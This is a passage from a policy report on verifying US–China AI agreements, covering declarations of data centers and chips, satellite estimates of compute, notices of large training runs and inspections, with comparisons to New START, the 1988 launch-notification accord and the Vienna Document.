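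This works only while such projects stay large. Katzke and Futerman think that satellites could easily spot one, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that concealment makes detection harder. Unconcealed facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents (a measure based on Nvidia's H100 chip), while monitors cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), AI research needs relatively few chips, so a state might do much of the dangerous work at such a site.

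They also argue that rivals need less assurance than pessimists suppose. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, a game in which each state holds back as long as it trusts the other to do so. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. Holding back is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even weak verification would be enough. But the result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, q would have to be above 50%. If it were more than 10, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, where transparency alone is not enough. Katzke and Futerman set the payoff low because they expect a race to bring a high risk of war, loss of control of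 the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Leaders who are confident they could control a superintelligence would set it higher.

### When better monitoring makes a deal harder

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse, whereas Katzke and Futerman treat verification as something that governments can improve until it is good enough. Daley imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare all training runs above a certain size. To check a declaration, monitors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites do secret government work.

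AI makes disclosure riskier because it can combine even narrow reports with satellite pictures, power use and hiring records to work out a laboratory's plans. A government also has to worry about what future AI will find in data it hands over today. The government may therefore share less, which leaves its rival with more doubt and more reason to ask for access.

Domestic politics can keep this cycle going. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were judgments about how much doubt a government should tolerate, not the product of any instrument. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that the agreement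 is worthless.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability," which means building the monitoring system so that the inspected state can check what the system collects, keeps and passes on. Daley conjectures that this could work against a hostile government, but expects some leakage whatever the design.

### Partial assurance and protected secrets

The trade-off is easier to manage if a rival doesn't need certainty. A state considering sabotage only needs enough assurance that it isn't afraid enough to attack. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring never has to be perfect, because the builder also loses if the deal collapses. The INF negotiators knew that the Soviets could hide some violations and went ahead anyway. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman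 think full access might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept. But the gap left the agreement open to criticism, and President Trump cited it when withdrawing the United States in 2018.

Another approach is to have a third party see everything and report only whether each state is complying. Both sides would have to trust its judgment and believe that the other's spies had not infiltrated it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would instead have its technical body pass all its information, unfiltered, to the United States and China. That would make it hard for the body to hide a violation from either government, but each would also see whatever the inspectors had learned about the other.

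Technology may allow a state to prove a specific fact without revealing anything else, as the sensor did at the missile factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sees unique potential in such methods for large-scale AI. Nuclear history gives reason for caution, because verification under American and Russian treaties has mostly covered the destruction of missiles and bombers rather than warheads. This is partly because, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), checking a warhead without revealing its design has long been difficult.

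AI also lacks some of the physical evidence that made nuclear checks convincing. INF inspectors could tell some missiles apart by their neutron emissions, and experts on both sides could confirm the measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable way to show in advance that an AI system will not cause harm. The amount of computing used in a training run is closer to a physical quantity, so a state may be able to prove that a run was small long before it can prove that a model is safe.

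## Declaring data centers and computing power

Two governments that don't trust each other could naturally start by declaring to each other their data centers and the computing power inside them, because governments can count chips, buildings and power lines, and rivals can check some of those counts from a distance. The evidence on how well such declarations would work comes from a draft treaty, the lists that the United States and Russia exchanged under their last nuclear arms treaty, and private researchers who already track data centers.

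### What a government would declare

A useful declaration would list each large data center's location, owner and general purpose, the number and type of its chips, and how much power it can supply to them. A rival can check some of these items much more easily than others.

| Item | What it tells the rival | Evidence the rival can gather alone |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where to look | Satellite images, building permits |
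| Number and type of chips | How much computing the site can do | Chip sales, customs data, estimates from power capacity |
| Power capacity | Roughly how many chips the site can run | Cooling equipment, substations, permits |
| Owner and main customers | Whose project it could be | Company statements, though rental deals are often secret |
| Broad use | Whether the site trains new models or serves customers | Very little |

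Because most American AI chips belong to private companies, Washington would need a law requiring them to report their chips. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Congress applied to private firms through a 1998 law backed by Commerce Department rules. Beijing could probably collect such reports more easily. But Chinese companies must assist their government on request, as the AI Frontiers commentary notes, so American analysts may suspect that Beijing told the companies what to leave out.

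The draft treaty proposes the most detailed declaration. Within 120 days, each government would register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers where available, and connections to each other, which help determine whether they can train a model together. Governments would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies would keep their chips, though owners of small clusters might have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely. The threshold is low because the treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which 16 H100s could reach in about two years. In an earlier stage, the United States and China would only exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, the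 hardware that runs them, and the location and capacity of their data centers.

Governments would also have to decide how much detail to give. A national total reveals the least, but a rival can compare it only with national figures, such as chip sales. A rival could compare regional totals with the load on the electricity grid. Only a list of sites lets a rival check each entry against a satellite image, but it also tells an attacker where the sites are. India and Pakistan accept that risk when they exchange lists of nuclear facilities. Governments can also share more with each other than with the public. Under START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides kept the detailed data classified and published totals twice a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data Exchange*.

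### What a rival can see without permission

Private researchers have shown that outsiders can find and identify AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group's staff read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, searched satellite images for freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Substations are harder to spot in China, where a building often covers them.

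The cooling equipment also gives a rough count of the chips:

1. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so the number and size of the cooling fans show how much heat the site can remove.
2. Dividing that figure by an allowance for lighting and power supplies gives the power available to the computing hardware.
3. Dividing again by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips.

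For most servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch estimates the total power needed per chip by multiplying the chip's own power by 1.74. A 700-watt chip therefore needs about 1,220 watts, so a site with 100 megawatts for computing could hold about 82,000 such chips. Researchers also have to know which chip the site uses, and they usually infer this from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

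Other records can confirm these estimates. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch's count of fans implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147. Epoch's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, is small enough to expose a government that declares half of what a site holds, but not one that leaves out a tenth.

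China publishes fewer useful records, but outsiders can still estimate the capacity of its large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts that site at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, based on satellite images, company disclosures and the supply of Huawei's chips. The method fails for some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centers, which can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. Even a researcher who knows exactly what is in a building may not know who is using it.

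Public data on the world's AI data centers is incomplete. In September 2026, Epoch AI tracked 86 sites. By December 3, it estimated that its list covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%. Part of the gap is deliberate, because the list concentrates on the United States and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Trackers also disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch expected Amazon's campus in Indiana to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately and that Epoch doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. Intelligence agencies probably know more, because they have better satellites and can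 intercept communications, but they don't publish their error margins.

Transmission lines provide another check, because those that feed a large site are visible even in public satellite images. Aluminum smelters and desalination plants have similar lines, so the draft treaty suggests sending inspectors to every smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a data center.

Sales and customs records are useful because so few companies make advanced chips. A rival can estimate a country's supply from company accounts, trade statistics and factory output, and would learn far more if governments agreed to share the sellers' own records. The draft treaty would have chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and server makers such as Dell, give several years of sales records to their own governments, with foreign inspectors checking samples. The supply of parts also limits how many chips a country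 can make. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire 2028 domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, a part that AI chips depend on, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Showing that nothing is missing

A rival can check a declared site by looking at it, but satellite images can't prove that there are no undeclared ones. The best available way to look for those is to count chips. The number a country has made and imported, minus the number it has exported or destroyed, should equal the number it declares. Suppose records show that a million chips have entered a country, and its government can account for 940,000 in declared data centers and 40,000 that it has scrapped. The other 20,000 could be in a secret project, or they could be in warehouses or universities, or the records could be wrong.

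Smuggled chips make the accounting much worse because they are missing from the records or listed under another country. The draft treaty estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The Chinese government may not know the number either, since private traders handle many of the chips. Declaring them would expose the companies that evaded American export controls, so an honest declaration might require the United States to promise not to punish those companies.

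Companies replace their chips every few years, and the old ones can end up with resellers and repair shops, where nobody tracks them. A government could also report working chips as scrap. The draft treaty would therefore count broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and it suggests that governments buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret.

A rival may know exactly where rented chips are but not whose project they serve. If a Chinese company rents computing power in Malaysia, those chips don't count toward the total inside China, and Malaysia's declaration might list only the owner of the building. If both countries counted the chips, the world total would be too high. Governments would therefore need one list by territory and another by customer, and cloud companies would have to find out who their customers are, as banks do. ChinaTalk's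 *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States already needs such "Know Your Customer" rules to see how buyers get around its chip policies.

We can calculate how many missing chips would matter. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that the draft treaty uses as its measure. Suppose a large training run gets about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, from each chip.

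1. A declared site with 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs about **3 × 10^26** operations.
2. A single chip running for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, performs 1.26 × 10^22 operations.
3. A hidden run of 10^26 operations would therefore need 10^26 ÷ (1.26 × 10^22), or **about 8,000 chips** for a year.

So a secret project with 8% as many chips could do a third as much computation by running for four times as long. At 1,220 watts per chip, it would need about 10 megawatts, and Epoch warns that its methods can miss many sites below 100 megawatts. It would also have fewer than about 10,000 H100s, the level below which even unconcealed sites can't be reliably detected, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. A run of 10^26 operations is about 25 times as large as the draft treaty's estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

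Error margins given as percentages can mislead. If a country declares a million chips, a 1% error is 10,000 chips, more than the hidden run needs. Suppose those million chips are spread evenly over 20 sites, and a rival can estimate the number at each site as accurately as Epoch estimates power. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the rival's total will be within about 8% of the truth four times in five. That margin is still nearly 80,000 chips, enough for nine or ten hidden runs. If the errors share a cause, such as a wrong guess about which chip the country uses, they won't cancel out. To get the margin down to 8,000 chips, the rival would need to know the number at each site to within about 4%, which probably means counting them inside the building. Even then, it wouldn't know about buildings missing from the list.

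The tolerable error also shrinks over time. According to the draft treaty, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continues, 2,700 chips could do next year what takes 8,000 today, and about 900 could do it the year after.

Losing track of 8,000 chips need not be a disaster. The hidden project would need a year to do what the declared site could do in a month, which gives spies and whistleblowers more time to notice it. It would also have few chips to spare for experiments, and its owner's declared projects would probably remain far larger. A rival that mainly fears falling too far behind may be satisfied if declarations and outside estimates rule out a hidden project as large as the declared ones. But these measures would do little to reassure a rival that fears a careless developer losing control of its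 AI, because that might happen even in a small project.

### What the New START data exchange added

The United States and Russia exchanged declarations for 12 years under New START, a treaty that limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they had to report their warheads, missiles and launchers within 45 days of the treaty taking effect in 2011, then update the figures every six months. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* adds that the treaty's database listed the number, type and location of the weapons. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before certain new missiles left the factory.

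Notices kept the lists current between updates. Each side reported whenever a heavy bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* reports that the two sides had exchanged 21,727 notices and carried out 328 inspections by 2021. The treaty also barred them from interfering with each other's satellites, a rule that the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* lists among its main transparency measures.

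Russia stopped sending data and notices under New START on February 28, 2023, and the United States then withheld its own. The resulting uncertainty shows how much the declarations had added to satellite monitoring. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia made no large breach of the limits in 2024. But Russia had been close to the warhead limit in its last declaration, and the department thought it might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year. It is hard to count the warheads on each missile by satellite. Under the treaty, Russia had to declare the number, and American inspectors could choose a missile and check. The department thought the risk of inspection also discouraged false declarations.

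Both sides can tolerate a few extra warheads. The State Department called the warhead question a serious concern but did not conclude that Russia's violations threatened American national security. A few thousand undeclared AI chips might matter more. The main reason to doubt that the treaty's methods would work as well for AI is the number and ownership of the items to be declared. The treaty covered at most 800 launchers and bombers on each side, all of them in government hands, whereas a single large data center can hold 100,000 chips that belong to a company.

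New START expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's limits informally. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, military planners on both sides are likely to rely more on worst-case assumptions now that they have less information. A declaration regime can end when relations deteriorate, as New START's did over the war in Ukraine, which is when a government most needs to know what its rival is doing.

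### How declarations go wrong

The most obvious way a declaration can fail is by undercounting. A government may undercount on purpose, and the AI Frontiers commentary warns that a country could spread false information to seem less advanced than it is and so avoid sabotage. It may also undercount by accident because a company failed to report. A government that is behind is tempted to overcount, since a high figure might make it look too strong to bully. A rival that finds either kind of false entry will probably trust the rest of the declaration less.

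Declarations also go out of date quickly. Epoch finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, that capacity would grow by about 80% between reports filed every six months, as under New START, and by about 35% between reports filed every 90 days. A list that was accurate when filed could therefore look false by the time a satellite passes over. Dating every entry and giving notice of major changes between reports would help.

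Definitions of a data center can change over time or differ between governments from the start. Epoch AI usually treats buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart, with the same operator or hardware owner, as one data center. A government that used a shorter distance would report more sites, and some might then be small enough to fall below a reporting threshold. Measures of computing power also vary. Chips run faster with less precise numbers, so Epoch's figure for an H100, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, is about twice the draft treaty's, which uses 16-bit. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, cites a Chinese target of 300 exaflops (300 × 10^18 operations per second) by 2025, measured in 32-bit arithmetic. A reader who assumed 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic would wrongly convert this to about 150,000 or 300,000 H100s. A definition doesn't have to be perfect as long as both sides use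 it. New START, for example, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

Honest mistakes may be the most dangerous failure because they can look like cheating. Nvidia's GB200 contains two B200 chips, and Epoch finds that people in the industry often say "GB200" when they mean "B200". A company that reports "50,000 GB200s" could therefore have 50,000 chips or 100,000. A rival can also make mistakes when it estimates a site's capacity. When Epoch first analyzed a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausible for a building of that size. Epoch's staff found the error, but a frightened intelligence agency might have concluded that Microsoft was hiding most of its chips.

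Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5% chance that a government is cheating. It expects to find a mismatch between the declaration and its own estimates 90% of the time if the government is cheating, and 30% of the time if it is honest. Finding a mismatch raises the rival's estimate of the chance of cheating to 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.285), or about 14%. The rival in the earlier example attacked once it put the chance of harm above 10%, so an innocent mismatch could be enough to cause an attack if the rival took cheating as proof of a dangerous project. If better records cut the rate of honest mismatches from 30% to 5%, a mismatch would raise the rival's estimate further, to about 49%, but an honest government would come under suspicion much less often.

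## Giving notice of large training runs

Even a perfect declaration of a country's data centers would leave a rival guessing when a company will start training its next leading model, or why a site's power use has suddenly doubled. A notice would instead announce what is about to happen there. The evidence on such notices comes from Cold War agreements on missiles and armies, and from untried proposals for AI.

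### Missile launches: the 1988 agreement

A missile test can look on radar like the start of an attack. Early rules on giving notice of launches left gaps, according to the U.S. State Department's history of the problem. A 1971 accord required the United States and the Soviet Union to give notice only of launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. Warnings to ships and aircraft under a 1972 accord on incidents at sea did not have to identify the hazard as a missile. The SALT II treaty, which never took effect, did not require notice of launches from submarines.

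The agreement the two governments signed in Moscow on May 31, 1988, closed these gaps. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. A notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new notice.

The agreement also lets each side withhold details that would help an attacker. Submarines depend on staying hidden, and a notice of a submarine launch only has to name a quarter of an ocean, or a particular sea or bay. The side giving notice decides how large an impact area to announce. The other side still learns enough to interpret a radar track.

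Nobody knows how many wars missile launch notices have prevented, but the American and Russian governments kept them when they gave up more demanding measures. China Daily reported that in 2023, after the New START data exchange broke down, a Russian official told reporters that Moscow would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement and acknowledged an American promise to do the same.

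The agreement doesn't limit launches, and a government planning a surprise attack could send a false notice. It also binds only two countries. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) warns that the danger of misreading a launch is growing because more countries and private companies now launch missiles and space rockets. Notices that only one side sends may not last. The Moscow Times' *US agrees to announce missile launches* reported that Russia gave voluntary notice of missile tests and satellite launches for years, then stopped because the United States and others were not doing the same. The United States later agreed to announce most of its own launches.

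### Military exercises: the Vienna Document

An army can gather for an exercise and then invade. The Vienna Document, a set of commitments that European states, the United States and Canada first adopted in 1990, is meant to make such gatherings easier to interpret. CVCE (2005), an online archive of European history, reproduces the 1999 version, which requires 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armored vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. The notice gives the exercise's purpose, dates, area and level of command, and the forces taking part.

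When an exercise reaches 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, the host must also invite up to two observers from each of the other states. It briefs them daily and gives them a map, but can keep them out of restricted sites. Each November, governments exchange calendars of the next year's exercises. A state may hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops only once in three years, and must announce it more than a year ahead.

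Under these rules, a large unannounced gathering of troops is itself a warning sign. The rules also let any state ask to inspect an area where it suspects an unannounced exercise, though no state has to accept more than three inspections a year.

The biggest loophole in the rules on military exercises is for those that commanders order without warning their own troops. The host has to give notice of these only when they begin, and needn't invite observers unless they last more than 72 hours. A government can also avoid giving notice by keeping an exercise just below 9,000 troops, or by splitting a large one between separate commands. Before invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia massed forces near the border and described part of the build-up as exercises.

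The thresholds have also become dated. In 2011, the OSCE, the European security organization responsible for the document, agreed to issue a new edition at least every five years. In 2012, members of its Parliamentary Assembly proposed lowering the thresholds to suit modern warfare. But Russia was still objecting to an update in late 2020, according to Akarinohon's entry *Vienna Document*. Thresholds for AI would go out of date much faster.

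### What should trigger a notice

A government can only warn a rival about training runs it knows about. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify their own government before training a leading model, and suggests that this could later grow into a safety review or a requirement for approval. The rules would have to define which runs require notice.

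The simplest trigger for notice is the amount of computation planned. Developers know it in advance, and a rival can at least check whether the declared sites have enough chips. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

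But computation is becoming a worse guide to capability. The computation needed for a given ability may be falling much faster than the draft treaty's two-thirds a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of a threefold to sixtyfold fall each year. At the slow end, a run of 3.3 × 10^25 operations next year could match one of 10^26 today. At the fast end, 1.7 × 10^24 would be enough. A threshold that catches every leading model this year could miss an equally capable one next year, and the estimates vary too widely to show how quickly to lower it.

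Developers can also improve a model without a large new run. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes four ways to stay under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more computation on each answer. The European and American thresholds do not count inference, the computation used to run a finished model. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model does more work each time someone uses it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also calls a limit on large training runs imprecise, because much of the danger may come from later training or from inference.

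Governments could fix part of this by counting every stage of training. *Thomson* (2026), the developers' report on the Thomson models, does so using an EU formula that multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilization. It gives separate figures for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, and includes 32 chips that only graded the model's answers.

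Counting every stage would still miss progress that AI systems make by doing research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development that AI finished by itself, with only broad direction from people, grew from 1% to 26%. Better algorithms found this way could make the next model much stronger without a larger run. Current reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies should measure.

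A second possible trigger is AI doing AI research without human direction, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider the clearest example of an intolerable project. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. They recommend that companies report this confidentially to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also suggests tracking the number and length of experiments that AI agents run, and designing summary statistics that companies could securely share with international partners.

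Whether a developer must give notice can depend heavily on how a treaty measures AI's share of the work. If a treaty required notice once AI did half the work, Anthropic would have crossed that threshold by May 2026 measured by the share of its code written by AI, but not by August measured by the share of work AI did with little supervision. Satellites cannot detect either share.

A third possibility is to give notice when developers expect a model to reach an agreed level of capability. This trigger is the closest to what a rival fears, but developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it. Capability is therefore a better trigger for an update during a run than for the first notice.

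| Trigger | When the developer knows | What a rival can check | What the trigger misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned computation | Before the run | Whether declared sites have enough chips | Efficient runs, extra inference, AI-led research |
| AI doing AI research | Gradually, from internal records | Very little | Work that companies don't measure or measure differently |
| Expected capability | Roughly before the run, better after tests | Little without access to the model | Abilities that nobody tests for |

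The Vienna Document's use of alternative thresholds would suit AI. A company could be required to give notice if its planned computation across all stages of training exceeded one threshold, or if a partly trained model's test results exceeded another. Research automation increases gradually, so regular reports would probably track it better than one-time notices. Ansari's survey suggests that monitoring inference in a rival state is unlikely to work. It covers 20 ways to monitor or control the use of finished models and finds none adequate against a capable government that runs the models itself.

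### How early, and what comes after

Notice of a missile test can come shortly before launch because the test is over within an hour, but notice of a military exercise must come early enough for observers to travel. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so even a notice sent on the first day would reach a rival long before the model was finished. Thirty days' warning, the period the 1991 START treaty used for some changes to warhead numbers, would leave time for questions. Much earlier notice would mostly expose company plans that might change.

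Updates matter more for AI than for missiles because an AI project changes as it goes along. At the midpoint, the developer could report the computation used so far and any test results that exceeded expectations. At the end, it could report the total computation used in each stage. It should also give an update when it releases the model or starts using it internally, since the model may speed up the company's research before anyone outside can use it. Developers can resume training after a run ends, so a treaty would have to define how much further training requires a new notice.

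Proposals differ in how much developers would have to disclose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that specialized hardware could verify how much computation and data a run used, the model's size, the amount of reinforcement learning, and when developers tested the model and with what results. The draft treaty would go much further. For runs above 10^22 operations, developers would have to show inspectors all their training code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing before it began, which is closer to a license than a notice. In an earlier stage of the same plan, the two countries would only give each other advance notice of major training runs and releases.

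### A sample notice

Suppose a company plans to train a model on 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days, at 40% of their peak speed, and then use 50,000 of them for 60 days of reinforcement learning at 30%. The EU formula gives about 3.1 × 10^26 operations for the first stage and 0.8 × 10^26 for the second, or 3.9 × 10^26 in total. On February 1, its government might send a rival this notice:

| Field | Entry | What it reassures about | What it gives away |
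|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Run 7 | Later updates concern the same run | Almost nothing |
| Start | First half of March | A jump in power use has an ordinary explanation | When to begin an attack or spying |
| Expected end | August | The rival has time to ask questions | An attacker's deadline and a likely product launch |
| Place | A declared site in the western region | The run isn't at a secret site | Little, unless the region has only one large site |
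| Computation | 3 to 5 × 10^26, about a fifth in reinforcement learning | The size of the run | The budget and part of the training method |
| Purpose | General commercial use | Very little, since anyone could write it | Very little |
| Expected ability | At most one agreed band above the company's best model | A sudden leap is not planned | How fast the company is advancing |
| Role of AI | People approve all changes to the training method | Humans still direct the research | How far the company has automated its work |
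| Safety tests | Midpoint and end; a named official can stop the run | Somebody is watching for loss of control | Whom to bribe or deceive to halt the run |
| Next update | May 15 | Waiting will bring better information | Almost nothing |

The start, computation and next update are the most useful fields because the rival can compare them with what it sees. The fields on expected ability and the role of AI address deeper fears, but the rival has to take the developer's word for them. The expected end is probably the most dangerous field, because a government considering sabotage can use it to estimate roughly how long it has before the company can copy the finished model to other sites. The notice could omit the official's name and the exact reinforcement learning share without losing much.

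Suppose that in May the model scores two bands higher than the company's best instead of the one it forecast. Reporting this may alarm the rival, but if the company doesn't report it, a later leak would discredit the rest of the notice. The notice should therefore include what the company will do if a result exceeds the forecast, such as pausing until the two governments have talked.

### Notice starts a clock

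The main objection to giving notice is that it could help an attacker decide when to strike and prompt a competitor to hurry. In the earlier example, where sabotage had a 50% chance of working, a rival attacked if it put the probability of harm above 10%. If knowing the schedule raised the chance of success to 60%, that threshold would fall to about 8.3%. A rival that had put the probability of harm at 9% would now attack unless the notice lowered its estimate by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

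Giving no notice is also risky, since the rival may notice the activity and assume the worst. Barnett and Scher think that mutual deterrence through threats of sabotage stays stable only if states can see a great deal of each other's AI projects. A notice may also reveal little new if the rival already knows about the site, although start and end dates are harder to see from orbit than buildings.

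Delaying the notice would give a rival less time to act on it before the run ends. A government could send it two weeks after a three-month run begins and leave out the expected end date, and the rival would still have most of the run to ask questions. Waiting until the model is finished would leave the rival no time to act on the notice, but it would also give no warning, so a rival that saw power use rise in March would have no explanation until August.

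The government could instead give the full notice to a neutral body, which would pass on only a summary or keep it sealed unless the rival raised a concern. This would protect the schedule better from competitors than from spies. Governments could also limit who reads the notices. A START annex on notifications restricted certain contents to officials who needed them to carry out the treaty. A similar rule for AI would have to stop governments from passing notices to their own companies, and that would be hard to police.

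Vague figures hide a company's plans, but they also hide what a rival most wants to know. If a notice gave computation only as a band from 10^26 to 10^27, it would leave a tenfold uncertainty, equal to about two years of better algorithms if efficiency improves threefold each year. A band that spans a factor of three would hide about one year. Companies would probably accept the wider band more readily, but a frightened rival would assume that every run was at the top of it.

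Giving only an approximate place and end date seems the best compromise, since the rival loses little and an attacker is not given the details it most needs. The 1988 agreement did much the same for submarine launches. Radar can detect a missile launch that nobody announced, but a rival may be unable to tell an unannounced training run from a data center serving customers. Until it can, a missing notice will be a much weaker warning for AI than it was for missiles.

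## Placing inspectors and resident observers at data centers

A suspicious rival has no reason to believe a training notice that says people approve every change to the training method, but an inspector can visit the site and check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to check what AI chips are doing, rates physical inspection as something governments could start today. The main drawback of inspection is labor, since people can't watch every site all the time.

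The obstacles to inspections have mostly been political, as the Soviet refusals of the 1960s showed. Even the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, agreed on its model inspection rules only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* therefore treats data center inspections as a long-term goal. How much an inspection reassures a rival, and how much sensitive information it exposes, depends on who the inspectors are, how long they stay and where they may go.

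### Whose inspectors

A frightened government will most readily believe its own people. Under the INF Treaty and New START, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) sent inspectors to each other's sites, and each team reported to its own government. This required each host to admit foreigners who might also work for an intelligence service.

Hosts have less to fear from an international body. The IAEA sends its own staff to nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends its own to chemical sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member of that convention that suspects another of violating it can request a "challenge inspection," and no citizen of either country may serve on the team. The accusing government may send an observer. The host can refuse to admit the observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

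A neutral team would be harder to staff for AI. Few people outside the United States and China have run a cluster of 100,000 chips, so an international body would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it inspects or from their competitors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty, would create a joint technical body but also support separate American and Chinese efforts to check compliance. As a compromise, the United States and China might each name a few members of an international team. The host would admit fewer of its rival's citizens, and the rival would still hear from somebody it trusts.

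The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so an equal quota of, say, ten inspection visits to each country would cover very different shares of their compute. A quota based on the number of chips would be fairer, but it would put far more foreign inspectors in the United States than in China, which Congress might not accept.

### Visits or permanent posts

New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice before landing in the country and named the site only after they arrived. The host therefore had little time to hide a missile and could not know in advance which site would be inspected.

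A similar quota for data centers would give modest odds of catching a violation. Suppose a country has 40 large sites, one of them breaks the rules all year, and a visit always exposes the violation.

1. If inspectors pick 10 of the 40 sites at random, the chance that they pick the guilty one is 10/40, or **25%**.
2. If the violation continues for three years, the chance of missing it every time is 0.75³, or 42%, so inspectors catch it with a probability of 58%.
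3. If the violation is a three-month training run and the visits are spread evenly over the year, only two or three visits fall within it. The chance of catching it is about 6%.

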